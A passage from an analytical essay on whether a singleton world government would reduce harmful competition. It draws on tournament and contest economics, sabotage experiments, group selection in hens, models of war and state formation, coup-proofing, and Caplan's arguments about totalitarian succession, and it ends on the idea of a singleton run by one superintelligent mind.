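If an extra unit of skill raises a worker's chance of winning by g, it is worth (W₁ − W₂) × g to the worker, who will keep building skill until the next unit would cost more than that. The prizes affect how hard people try only through the gap between them, though the overall level of the prizes affects whether people enter the contest.

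Suppose an extra unit of skill is worth 10 to the firm and raises the worker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If the gap between the prizes is 200, the extra unit is also worth 10 to the worker, because 5 per cent of 200 is 10. The worker therefore has as much reason to acquire it as under a piece rate that paid the full value of the output. In general, the best gap is the value of a unit of output divided by g, the amount by which an extra unit of skill raises the chance of winning. Lazear and Rosen proved that when workers don't mind risk, a competitive tournament and a piece rate are equally efficient.

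"Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts" uses the idea of pay as a prize to explain some otherwise puzzling salaries. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skills triple in a day. The high salary makes sense as a prize, even if the president's work is not worth that much, because it encourages people to work hard throughout their careers in the hope of winning it.

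A singleton could use the same method on its governors, with the best provinces or a seat in the capital as prizes. Under the formula, when luck matters more, an extra unit of skill improves the chance of winning by less, so the gap between winner and loser must grow to keep people trying equally hard. If luck doubled in the example above, the gap would have to rise from 200 to 400. A governor's results depend heavily on harvests, weather and whatever the last governor left behind, so a ruler who wanted governors to work hard might have to make losing very unpleasant.

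A ruler with perfect surveillance would have less need to make people compete, because it could see who was working and reward them directly. The surveillance that might keep a singleton secure could therefore remove one of its reasons for setting people against each other. But the ruler might still play subordinates off against each other to stop any of them from becoming a threat.

Workers in the basic model can improve only their own output, but in a real office they can often damage someone else's, or at least its reputation. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) added this possibility to the model. Because only rank matters, reducing a rival's output by one unit improves a worker's position against that rival just as much as producing one more unit.

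Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested what happens when people have the opportunity. They gave 160 students, in 20 sessions of eight, half an hour to prepare letters. For each one, a student filled in a name and address on a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. Afterwards, each student counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one from each person's box on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. The experimenters also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count all the envelopes and judge whether they were fit to deliver.

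Some students earned a piece rate of one dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate, and the most productive student in the room, as judged by the supervisor alone, also won 25 dollars. A third group also had a 25-dollar prize, but each student's score was the average of eight assessments, one from the supervisor and seven from the other students, so students could improve their own chances by marking the others down.

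| Pay scheme | Envelopes per student | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted count according to the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Prize, with the supervisor judging | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Prize, with the students' ratings counting | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The prize made students produce about one more envelope each, as long as their rivals couldn't affect the result. When rivals could, students produced fewer envelopes than under a plain piece rate. In that group, fewer than half of the students' counts of each other's envelopes were accurate. A student who had made four more envelopes than the person counting them could expect credit for only about three of those four extra envelopes. In nine cases, a student recorded a rival's output as zero.

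Nobody had destroyed any envelopes. Carpenter and colleagues think that production fell because people saw little point in working hard if others were going to misreport the results. Only about 60 per cent of the students in this group expected an honest count, compared with nearly 90 per cent across the whole experiment. The fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared once the researchers controlled for these expectations. But the researchers asked about expectations only after the session, so some answers may reflect what had just happened.

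Very few students gave every rival a zero, as anyone who cared only about winning would have done. But even when the ratings had no effect on pay, students competing for a prize marked each other down by nearly one envelope on average, while those on piece rates tended to be slightly generous. The prize-seekers' underrating was only marginally significant, but it suggests that some people act against their rivals even when they have nothing to gain.

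A sensible ruler would probably drop a contest that lowered production, but some contests increase sabotage and still benefit the ruler. In the main version of Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, 96 students played in groups of four for 30 rounds, with one student as employer and the other three as workers. The employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's pay and that of the two losers. Each worker then chose an amount of effort and an amount of sabotage, and the sabotage reduced the output of both other workers.

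With equal wages, average effort was 24.9 and average sabotage was 5.7. With a prize for the winner, effort rose to 37.9 and sabotage nearly doubled, to 11.0. Average output still rose, from 13.6 to 16.0. Employers offered a prize in 59 per cent of rounds and equal wages in 29 per cent, and made no offer in the rest. A ruler who looked only at total output might reasonably keep a contest like this one going, even though much of the workers' extra effort went into undoing each other's work.

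The result changed when all four players could send messages to each other. Employers chose equal wages in 60 per cent of rounds. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4 and average output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. The benefits for effort and sabotage faded in the last round, when the players had no further dealings to consider. So people may be able to end a destructive contest by talking, at least if they can speak to the person who sets the terms and expect to deal with each other again. The governor of a distant province may be unable to speak to that person or to count on future dealings with the others.

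Losing either contest cost a student a little money, so neither was harsh in itself. But they show how a contest can turn people against each other when the organiser only wanted them to work harder. We can't infer from the experiments how far governors would go if they were competing for a province or to avoid prison, but they would certainly have more reason to cheat than someone hoping to win 25 dollars.

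### If the singleton is good

People who hope for a singleton may reply that they meant a good one, not any of these rulers, and that a good singleton would see what was happening at the wells and stop it.

A good singleton would probably make competition gentler, but this argument relies mainly on the singleton's goodness. The original argument was supposed to show that having no rivals leads to gentler competition. Alexander's Gardener has no rivals, but it is a gardener and not just an owner because it also "optimizes for human values". According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky held that it is *possible* to create a singleton "that won't do nasty things", and that this may be better than leaving many agents to fight over resources. We can't infer from either claim what to expect from a singleton if we know only that it is a singleton. Bostrom says that singletons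 could be "good, bad, or neutral".

Two world governments could have equal power and no rivals, yet respond differently to a drought. One might cap the price of water and send tankers to people who can't pay, while the other only guards the wells. Since both are equally unified, unity can't explain why people would die of thirst under the second but not the first.

Unity still matters because rivals may constrain even a good government. If Bostrom is right, a country that protects its people from competition may eventually lose out to countries that don't. A singleton has no rivals, so its ruler is equally free to govern well or badly.

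A good government does not necessarily need to wait for a singleton. Assadi points out that many practices survive today even though they seem to put countries at a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and they could probably grow richer by using more of it. Rivalry between states evidently leaves governments some freedom, which they can use to feed people who lose their jobs or treat them when they are ill. Assadi suspects that this freedom may be temporary. People are now far richer than survival requires, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to favour one set of institutions over another. If growth and invention slow down, competition may leave governments much less freedom. The case for a singleton is therefore stronger for the distant future than for the present.

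Even a singleton with good intentions could manage competition badly. It might keep a great deal of competition, for the sake of freedom or discovery, and try to make sure that nobody lost too much by it, but misjudge how much was too much. It could also set up a contest that looked harmless and find, as the envelope experimenters did, that the contestants had started to undermine each other. It would have to notice such problems and be willing to change the rules.

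A singleton would also have to stay good. A commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* cited Lord Acton's dictum that power corrupts. Yudkowsky replied that Acton was talking about humans, and that a properly designed AI would not develop the human weakness for power. He did not think this made the whole problem easy. Somebody would still have to work out how to build such an AI, and everyone else would have to trust the people who set it up.

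## How rivalry between groups affects conflict within them

A country that expects an invasion has good reason to stop its generals plotting against each other. If the threat disappears, so does that reason, but the generals can still plot. A lack of outside rivals may therefore make internal conflict worse.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that as the threat of outside competition weakens, large-scale politics becomes "freer to focus on internal conflicts and rent seeking". Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture existing wealth or power instead of producing more, as when a firm hires lobbyists to win it a monopoly. Hanson mentions the point only briefly, in a list of the known drawbacks of global governance, so the argument needs more detail.

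A rival group might discourage infighting because people see the danger and hold back. This effect can appear or disappear within days. It is also unreliable, since a general who expects to lose may make a private deal with the invader, and a foreign power can pay one faction to fight another.

Rivalry can also reduce infighting even when no one sees the danger. Groups that waste their strength fighting among themselves grow more slowly or get conquered, so eventually most surviving groups are those whose members held back. This takes much longer than responding to a known threat, but it can produce habits and institutions that outlast the threat for a while.

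### Restraint in two groups and in one

Charles Darwin described the slower process in 1871, in a passage that the philosopher Samir Okasha quotes. Darwin wrote that a tribe with many members who were ready to help each other and sacrifice themselves "would be victorious over most other tribes". But Okasha explains that within any one tribe, self-sacrificing members do less well than selfish ones.

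George Price later found an equation that keeps these two effects apart. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, describes how Price's multilevel version divides selection into a part between groups and a part within them. Suppose that everyone is either restrained or aggressive, and that children always take after their parents. Then

w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E[cov(w, p)]

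where:

- w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. A person's fitness is the number of successors they leave in the next generation.
- Δp̄ is the change in the restrained share of the population over one generation.
- W is the average fitness in a group, and P is the restrained share of that group.
- w is one person's fitness, and p is 1 if that person is restrained and 0 if they are aggressive.
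- Cov(W, P) is the covariance of W and P across groups. It is positive if groups with more restrained members grow faster.
- cov(w, p) is the covariance of w and p among the members of one group. It is negative if restrained people do worse than their aggressive neighbours.
- E is the average over all the groups. Larger groups count for more in this average and in Cov(W, P), in proportion to their size.

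The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own averages. The equation is true by arithmetic, whatever makes some people or groups do better than others.

Suppose group A has 80 restrained members and 20 aggressive ones, while group B has 20 restrained and 80 aggressive. Everyone's fitness starts at 1 plus the restrained share of their group, because people do better when fewer of their neighbours rob them. Restrained people then lose 0.2, because they pass up chances to rob. In group A, restrained people end up with a fitness of 1.6 and aggressive people with 1.8. In group B, the figures are 1.0 and 1.2.

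| | Restrained people | Aggressive people | Restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 → 128 | 20 → 36 | 80% → 78.0% |
| Group B | 20 → 20 | 80 → 96 | 20% → 17.2% |
| A and B together | 100 → 148 | 100 → 132 | 50% → 52.9% |
| One merged group | 100 → 130 | 100 → 150 | 50% → 46.4% |

Restraint becomes less common in both groups but more common overall, because group A grows by 64 per cent and group B by only 16 per cent. In Price's equation, the between-group term is 0.072 and the within-group term is −0.032. They add up to 0.04, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.4 gives a rise of 2.9 percentage points.

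If the two groups merge into one group of 200, half of whom are restrained, everyone benefits equally from the restraint of everyone else. Restrained people then have a fitness of 1.3 and aggressive people 1.5, so the restrained share falls to 46.4 per cent. With only one group, there is no difference between groups for selection to act on, so the first term is zero and only the second term remains, now −0.05.

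The merger doesn't reduce the total population at first, since the next generation has 280 people either way. It slows growth later, as restraint dies out, because a population of only restrained people would grow by 80 per cent each generation, while one of only aggressive people wouldn't grow at all.

But keeping the groups apart isn't enough to preserve restraint. If A and B keep growing side by side under the same rules, the restrained share of the total population peaks at about 60 per cent in the fifth generation and is back below half by the eleventh. By then, 98 per cent of people belong to group A, where aggression has been spreading all along. The gain lasts only if groups keep re-forming, with restrained people tending to group together, or if more restrained groups keep replacing less restrained ones.

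The groups also have to differ enough in their mix of members. If A had started with 70 restrained members and B with 30, the overall restrained share would have fallen from 50 to 49.3 per cent in the first generation. Rivalry between two powers with a similar mix of people may therefore do little to curb aggression in either, at least through selection.

Groups can remain separate for the purposes of the equation even after a political union. Suppose A and B are valleys with their own canals, and a world government takes over both. If each valley still keeps the benefits of its own good behaviour, and people rarely move between them, the more restrained valley still grows faster. A kind singleton might weaken this selection between the valleys. If it sent grain from the well-run valley to the badly run one, it would save lives and also reduce the difference in growth that had favoured restraint.

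### Breeding hens by the cage

The numbers in the example are invented, but poultry breeders have tried something similar with real hens. Hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the hens that lay the most eggs also tend to be the nastiest, and breeding from them to get more eggs can lower the total.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead selected or rejected whole families for breeding. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed hens with the same father together in one cage. A hen that laid well by tormenting her sisters would lower the cage's performance, and with it her family's chance of being selected.

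In the second generation, 68 per cent of the hens died within a year. Most of the improvement came by the third generation, and by the sixth, annual mortality had fallen to 8.8 per cent. Mortality was about the same, at 9.1 per cent, among unselected hens that lived alone and so could not be pecked by others. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mainly because the hens lived longer, though they also laid more often.

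Because the unselected hens lived alone, those figures don't rule out that something else had made the shared cages safer. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe another comparison that helps with this. Three lines of hens with untrimmed beaks went into the same kind of 12-bird cage at 17 weeks of age, and researchers recorded how many had died by 58 weeks.

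| Line | Mortality in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|
| Selected by group | 20% |
| Unselected | 54% |
| Selected as individuals, in single cages | 89% |

The individually selected hens came from the same commercial stock as the others, but a company had kept breeding them for productivity in single cages for another 20 years. They laid more eggs than either of the other lines when caged alone, but nearly all of them died when caged with other hens. Breeding for individual productivity without selection between groups had also made the hens much more harmful to their cagemates.

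The hens in each of Muir's cages were close relatives, which makes selection by group much more powerful. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups*, tried to breed heavier quail, housing some with relatives and others with random companions. Average weight rose about ten times as fast over the generations among the birds housed with relatives, and fewer of them died. Relatedness isn't always essential. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments in which selection by group changed the population size of flour beetles even though the groups were random. But most citizens of a country are not close relatives, so rivalry between countries would probably change people's genes far more slowly than Muir's breeding changed the hens' genes.

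Muir's cages never fought each other. One person controlled all the birds and decided which families would have descendants. In this respect, the hen house was more like a singleton than a world of rival states. A singleton could reward provinces for keeping the peace among their own people, without letting the provinces threaten each other.

### War and large states

Groups pass on customs and institutions as well as genes. A conquered province may adopt its conqueror's laws, schools and religion within a few generations, and people in the same country may share these even if they are unrelated. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, used a computer model to test whether war between societies had spread the customs and institutions that allow millions of strangers to cooperate. Their examples are professional bureaucracies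 and trust in people outside one's own ethnic group. These help a large society as a whole but burden its smaller parts.

The model divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across. Each farming square begins as an independent state and may have some cooperative traits. It can gain or lose these at random, but loss is much more likely. Squares beside the Eurasian steppe also start with military technologies, which gradually spread outwards. These represent innovations such as chariots and cavalry.

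States then attack their neighbours. A state becomes more powerful as it gains territory and cooperative traits, and mountains help defenders. The chance that an attack succeeds is the attacker's power minus the defender's, divided by the sum of the two. For example, if the attacker has a power of 3 and the defender 1, the chance is one half. A weaker attacker always fails. A successful attacker annexes the square and may replace the culture there with its own, which is more likely if the attacker has more military technology. States can also fall apart, especially if they are large and have few cooperative traits.

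Turchin and colleagues compared the results with historical maps from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, measuring how often each square had belonged to a state of more than about 100,000 square kilometres in each of three periods of a thousand years. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation. It explained only 16 per cent when military technology no longer made conquerors more likely to impose their culture, and 17 per cent when the technology started in random places instead of beside the steppe.

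This is good evidence that intense warfare had something to do with where large states arose. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) later reached a similar conclusion by testing 17 possible causes against a large historical database. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technologies, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

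Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rebuilt the 2013 model from scratch and got a similar fit to the maps. The rebuilt model also tended to put large states where historical cities had the most people. But it didn't reproduce the shapes of actual empires, and most of its states at any time were tiny. Across the whole map, the locations of simulated attacks between states matched the sites of historical battles poorly. The match was better in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, though still modest, and records of battles elsewhere may be less complete.

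Madge and colleagues also tried making states more likely to attack weaker neighbours, instead of attacking in random directions as in the original model. Large states then quickly spread almost everywhere, including places where few had existed historically. The share of variation that the model explained fell from 66 to 22 per cent in the first period, from 66 to 39 in the second and from 49 to 26 in the third. The starting locations of the military technologies hardly mattered any more. The model's success therefore depends on its states choosing targets less carefully than real states probably did.

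The model has a more basic limitation when applied to singletons. Turchin and colleagues assumed that cooperative traits decay without war, so the model can't show that they do. Suppose that at each step a community has a 0.1 per cent chance of gaining a trait it lacks and a 1.9 per cent chance of losing one it has. Without war, only 5 per cent of the possible traits will be present in the long run. A single state covering the whole map would have nobody left to attack, so the assumption directly implies that its cooperative traits would dwindle to that level and that it would become more likely to fall apart.

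Turchin and colleagues give a historical reason for the assumption. After the Roman Empire collapsed, parts of western Europe gradually lost institutions such as professional bureaucracies and schools that produced a literate elite. But the empire's breakup had left these places with more independent neighbours than before. We therefore can't tell from this example whether the same institutions would decay in a large state that stayed in one piece and no longer had enemies.

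The model also doesn't measure how peaceful states are internally. Squares in the same state can't attack each other, so a state can break up but can't have a civil war. A society might become very good at organising millions of people to fight abroad while its ministers kept killing each other at home. The evidence therefore supports a link between war and large-scale organisation better than it supports Hanson's claim that politics turns inward when threats fade.

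Comparing large states with small ones wouldn't easily settle that claim either. Hanson points out that larger governments have to cover more diverse places and peoples, which can cause internal conflict and even armed rebellion. If a world government had more internal conflict than the countries it replaced, the cause might be its diversity rather than its lack of enemies.

Researchers also dispute whether conflict between groups made people more cooperative by nature. Proponents of this view have assumed that conflict between groups is uniquely intense in humans. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* argues that behavioural similarities between humans and chimpanzees challenge that assumption. This objection concerns genetic evolution over a very long period, so it is weaker against the claim that war spreads institutions.

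Rivalry can encourage cooperation without any fighting. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites a study finding that more competition between firms caused more cooperation inside them, and calls it the most direct support so far for cultural selection through competition between groups. Those firms presumably obeyed the same laws and couldn't conquer each other. A singleton could keep this sort of competition, although results from modern firms may not carry over to provinces or ethnic groups.

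### What the discipline costs

Even if rivalry between powers does keep internal conflict down, it may do terrible harm in the process. In Turchin and colleagues' model, cooperative traits spread when a conqueror replaces the culture of the people it has defeated. They call this "ethnocide", which can stand for religious conversion or the loss of a language, but also for expulsion or genocide, so the cooperation that emerges is partly that of the survivors.

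Rivalry may also make people kind only to their own side. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* reviews models in which conflict between groups makes altruism towards fellow members evolve together with hostility towards outsiders. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, call conflict between groups "uniquely destructive and wasteful". A world of rival powers could have very little infighting within each country and still lose more people to war than a singleton with a lot of infighting would lose to feuds and plots. Hanson accepts that global governance can suppress war between states, so any increase in internal conflict under a singleton has to be weighed against that benefit.

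A government can also discourage infighting directly. In the merged group of 200, aggression spreads because aggressive people have a fitness of 1.5, compared with 1.3 for restrained people. If courts reduced each aggressive person's fitness to 1.2, the restrained share would rise from 50 to 52 per cent in a generation, even with no rival group. Early states seem to have done something like this. The political scientist Azar Gat, whom Bower quotes in *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*, says that government rule and law enforcement reduced murders and blood feuds.

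The courts would have to keep punishing aggression, even when the aggressors had powerful friends. Foreign rivals give a ruler some reason to make sure they do, because a country that lets its factions rob each other may be too weak to defend itself. A singleton's ruler has no such reason, and may be tempted to use the courts against opponents instead. Hanson expects that as outside threats weaken, governments will become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

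## Struggles over who controls the singleton

A singleton may act as one agency towards everybody under it while the people who run it fight over who gives the orders. Customers of the American retailer Sears, Roebuck similarly dealt with a single company, but according to Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd (2007), the buyers who chose the goods and the store managers who sold them were two powerful "tribes" whose conflict was inevitable.

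### Office, holder and constitution

Suppose a world state has a president. The office is the presidency, with its power to tax and command the police. The holder is whoever is president. The constitution is the rules, written or unwritten, for who becomes president and what the president may do. The "single decision-making agency" at the top could mean the office, the holder or the constitution, and which one is meant affects whether the agency survives an upheaval.

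| Event | If the agency is the holder | If it is the office | If it is the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president loses an election | It ends, and a new one takes over | It survives | It survives |
| Guards arrest the president and install a general | It ends, and a new one takes over | It survives | It ends, unless coups are the accepted way to change presidents |
| The president dies and two heirs raise armies | It ended with the death | It stands empty until somebody wins | It has failed, at least for now |
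| A continent secedes | It survives | It survives, with less territory | It survives in what is left |

Secession ends the singleton, even if the president, the presidency and the constitution all survive, because the world state now has an independent rival. During a war of succession, there is no singleton while neither army can beat the other, though there may be one again within a year.

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent every threat to its own supremacy. He counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, so he can't mean the supremacy of the person in office, since a president who could prevent every threat to their own supremacy would never lose an election. If he means the supremacy of the office, a singleton could have a bloody palace coup every ten years and still meet his definition, because the plotters want to occupy the office, not abolish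 it. He sets a stricter condition for a *stable* singleton, which is that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. This rules out most coups but still allows vicious struggles that stay within the rules.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, draw a similar distinction for real dictatorships. When a dictator falls, the regime survives only if somebody from the same ruling group takes over. It ends if elected leaders take over or a different group sets up a new dictatorship.

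### One seat and nowhere to flee

In a discussion of world government on LessWrong, one commenter argued that conflicts between states would probably become conflicts between interest groups within one state. Another replied that warring parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations. That seems right about most parties today, but they are fighting over much less than control of the world. A party that loses an election in Portugal loses control of only one country. Its leaders can try again in a few years, and if the new government persecutes them, they can move to France.

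The legal scholar Ilya Somin points out in an essay for the Cato Institute that nobody could emigrate from a world government. A deposed world president couldn't flee to a friendly country, and a failed plotter couldn't wait abroad for another chance. This might deter some people from joining a plot, but those who did join would have more reason to fight to the end, and so would the president.

People fight over the difference between winning and losing. Suppose control of the world is worth 100 to a faction leader and comfortable exile is worth 40, so the difference is 60. If exile is impossible and losing means prison, which the leader values at −50, the difference rises to 150, even though control is still worth 100.

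### How much the contestants spend

Economists often study such struggles with a model named after Gordon Tullock, which Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out in detail. Each of n contestants spends money, for example on advertisements, lawyers or soldiers, to win a prize worth V. Losers don't get their money back. Each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, so one who spends a third of the total has a one-in-three chance.

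Suppose one contestant spends x and all the others together spend S. The contestant's chance of winning is x/(x + S), and one more unit of spending raises it by about S/(x + S)². It is worth spending more until

V × S/(x + S)² = 1

because after that an extra unit costs more than it brings in. If the contestants are all alike, they all spend the same amount, so S is (n − 1)x and x + S is nx. Then each spends V(n − 1)/n², and the total is

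V(n − 1)/n

Two factions competing for a prize worth 100 spend 25 each, or half the prize in total. Ten factions spend 9 each, or 90 per cent of the prize in total. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it gains 1 on average. If they could all agree to draw lots instead, each would gain 10 on average.

The faction leader who can't go into exile is effectively competing for a prize of 150 instead of 60. With two such leaders, total spending rises from 30 to 75. A larger prize also attracts more contestants. In Corchón's model, people can either join the contest or do productive work. If the work pays 4 and the prize is 100, five people join and spend 80 in total. If the prize is 400, ten people join and spend 360.

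These figures assume that the contestants are equally strong, value the prize equally, don't mind risk, and choose their spending without seeing what the others choose. They also assume that the spending produces nothing useful. The losses from an actual struggle for power could be smaller, for instance because members of a faction leave the hard work to each other. They could also be larger, since the formula leaves out damage to bystanders, such as homes destroyed in the fighting.

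Rivals spend less in total on a struggle for control when their strength is unequal. Suppose influence costs a challenger four times as much as it costs the incumbent, who already runs the police and the newspapers. With a prize of 100, they spend 16 each, compared with 25 each if they were evenly matched, and the incumbent wins four times out of five. A struggle between an entrenched ruler and a challenger may therefore use up less than one between two equal heirs.

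Rules can also make spending less effective. In a more general version of the model, a number ε measures how strongly spending affects the result, and total spending is εV(n − 1)/n. The basic model sets ε to 1, and if ε is 0, nobody spends anything because spending has no effect. If ε is 0.5, ten factions spend a total of 45 instead of 90. A secret ballot lowers ε because vote buyers can't check whether they got the votes they paid for.

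A fixed order of succession lowers the risk of civil war. In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Opalo reports that Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 28 European states over 800 years and found that successions substantially raised this risk. They looked at monarchs who died naturally, because unrest may cause a deposition but doesn't usually cause a natural death. *The Politics of Succession*, which they wrote with a colleague, finds that depositions and civil wars became less likely under primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* explains that while a king had living sons, the nobles could easily predict the next ruler and rally round him. The heir was sometimes incompetent, but the nobles did not have to fight over who would rule.

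Dividing power may also reduce how much factions spend on fighting for control. Suppose a constitution splits a world office worth 100 into five regional offices worth 20 each. If only two of the ten factions compete for each office, they spend a combined 10 on it, and total spending falls from 90 to 50. But if all ten compete in every region, the total is still 90, so division helps only if it keeps some factions out of some contests. Wärneryd's *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* models politics as a costly fight over shares of national income and finds that people spend less on it in a federal system than under a single central government.

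Federalism doesn't necessarily make national politics calmer. In the model in Gordon and Landa's *National Conflict in a Federal System*, states that want more public spending can pay for some of it themselves. States that want less can then benefit from their neighbours' programmes for free, which makes them even less willing to support national ones. The two groups' representatives in the national legislature may end up further apart than they would without federalism.

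### How dictators have lost power

All these remedies need somebody to enforce them. A singleton can enforce an agreement between two provinces, but no higher authority can enforce one between its president and its generals. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, regards this as a basic feature of dictatorship. A dictator can rarely govern alone, so he promises to share power with allies, and only their threat to overthrow him makes him keep the promise.

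Svolik collected data on all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost power by unconstitutional means. The cause was clear for 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed them | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising removed them | 32 | 11% |
| They stepped down under public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
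| An assassin killed them | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than twice as many of these leaders as everybody else combined. Foreign powers directly removed only about one in twenty, so a world without foreign powers would still have had most of these struggles. (The indirect effect could be larger, since foreign governments also pay plotters and shelter rebels.)

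The 68 per cent is a share of unconstitutional exits only, so it leaves out dictators who died of natural causes, lost a vote or handed power to a son. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* gives a similar share from another dataset, in which coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, but only about a third of all exits from power in autocracies.

Coups have also become rarer. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's data to 2012, reports that coups accounted for as much as half of all autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10 per cent in the decade before the article. The share of autocrats who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 per cent. Insiders are therefore not always the main danger. They might be again in a singleton with very good surveillance, which would make it hard for a crowd to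 gather but would give a great deal of power to whoever ran it.

Some dictators escape their allies' control. Svolik describes how a leader may start as first among equals and gradually take more power. The allies could stop him early, but they aren't sure a rebellion would succeed, and each step seems too small to justify the risk. Eventually they can no longer threaten him. Stalin, Castro and Saddam Hussein all reached this point, and none was overthrown by his inner circle. The contest at the top had more or less ended, though Stalin needed the purges to end it.

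Svolik thinks institutions can sometimes make sharing power work. If a ruling committee meets regularly and follows formal rules, its members can see at once when the leader breaks those rules. They are also less likely to launch a coup over a power grab they only imagined. A singleton could have such a committee, but its members would still have to be willing to act when they saw the leader break the rules.

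### Divide and rule

The armed men whom rulers need for protection can also depose them. Powell (2017) describes how vulnerable leaders build up "mutually suspicious" military organisations to counterbalance one another, and cites several studies that found this can make coups less likely.

Suppose a plotter has to win over every commander near the palace, and each one has a one-in-five chance of reporting the plot. The plot has an 80 per cent chance of going unreported if there is one commander, but only about 33 per cent if there are five. The ruler can reduce that chance further by rewarding informers and giving the commanders reasons to covet each other's budgets.

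*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Iraq's Republican Guard, which was separate from the regular army, had about 150,000 men around the time of the occupation of Kuwait, according to the Washington Institute. They earned more than regular soldiers, and a disproportionate number of their officers came from Saddam's home town and tribe. Saddam then added a Special Republican Guard and two militias, the Fedayeen Saddam and al-Quds, all of which reported directly to him, according to Strategic Study India (2014). The regimes Quinlivan studied also had several security agencies with overlapping jurisdictions, which "constantly monitor one another", according to a RAND summary.

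The arrangement worked in the sense that Saddam's own officers never removed him. A foreign invasion eventually did, but a singleton would have no foreign rivals to invade it.

A ruler with foreign enemies takes a risk by dividing the army, because units that spy on each other may fight badly together. A singleton's ruler wouldn't face that risk and could divide its forces much more. The guards might also be more tempted to seize power, since they would not have to defend it against a foreign enemy afterwards. In both ways, the weaker outside threat that concerns Hanson could make politics at the centre nastier.

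Divide and rule may also move violence elsewhere. Powell argues that the strategy is most likely to lead to civil conflict when a leader is too afraid of a coup to send his trusted forces away from the capital. Rebels in a distant province, which in a singleton might be a whole continent, then have less to fear.

### Caplan on a totalitarian world state

A totalitarian state tries to control nearly every part of its people's lives. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to relatively normal lives after Mao died. Caplan concludes that, apart from defeat in war, the main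 threat to such a regime is succession, because the next leaders may be less committed than the founders.

In *Evil Shortage*, Caplan (2010) argues that Gorbachev's generation lost power in the Soviet collapse because they weren't ruthless enough to keep it, and that Stalin would have held on by murdering a few million people.

Outside societies make the succession problem worse for a totalitarian regime. To avoid falling dangerously far behind its rivals, it has to let promising young officials learn how those rivals do things, and some of them come home disillusioned. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals to keep up with and no better-run country for its officials to visit. Caplan therefore thinks the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem. Somin mentions two possibilities,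 extending rulers' lives and testing successors for loyalty.

Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, and admitted that this involved guesswork. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours stresses that such a regime would need to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

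It might not need to start out totalitarian. Somin points out that even a small yearly risk adds up. If a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century. (Somin gives 37 per cent, which is the chance that it stays democratic.)

Caplan's argument is plausible, but it rests on a handful of regimes, and people can lose faith in a government without seeing a foreign one. They may remember better times or notice that a neighboring province is better fed. Officials in his world state would also still compete to lead it, and if the state could survive only under ruthless leaders, that contest would presumably be ruthless too. The state would be stable in the sense that its constitution lasted, but many office-holders could still die violently.

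Longer lives for rulers might not reduce these struggles either. A deputy who expects the leader to die in ten years can wait, but if the leader is never going to die, the deputy has to plot or give up on ruling.

### If the singleton is one mind

A single superintelligent machine might seem to avoid these struggles. It need not grow old, so it would not need a successor. It would hold the office itself, and its goals might serve as its constitution. With only one contestant, Tullock's formula gives zero spending on the contest.

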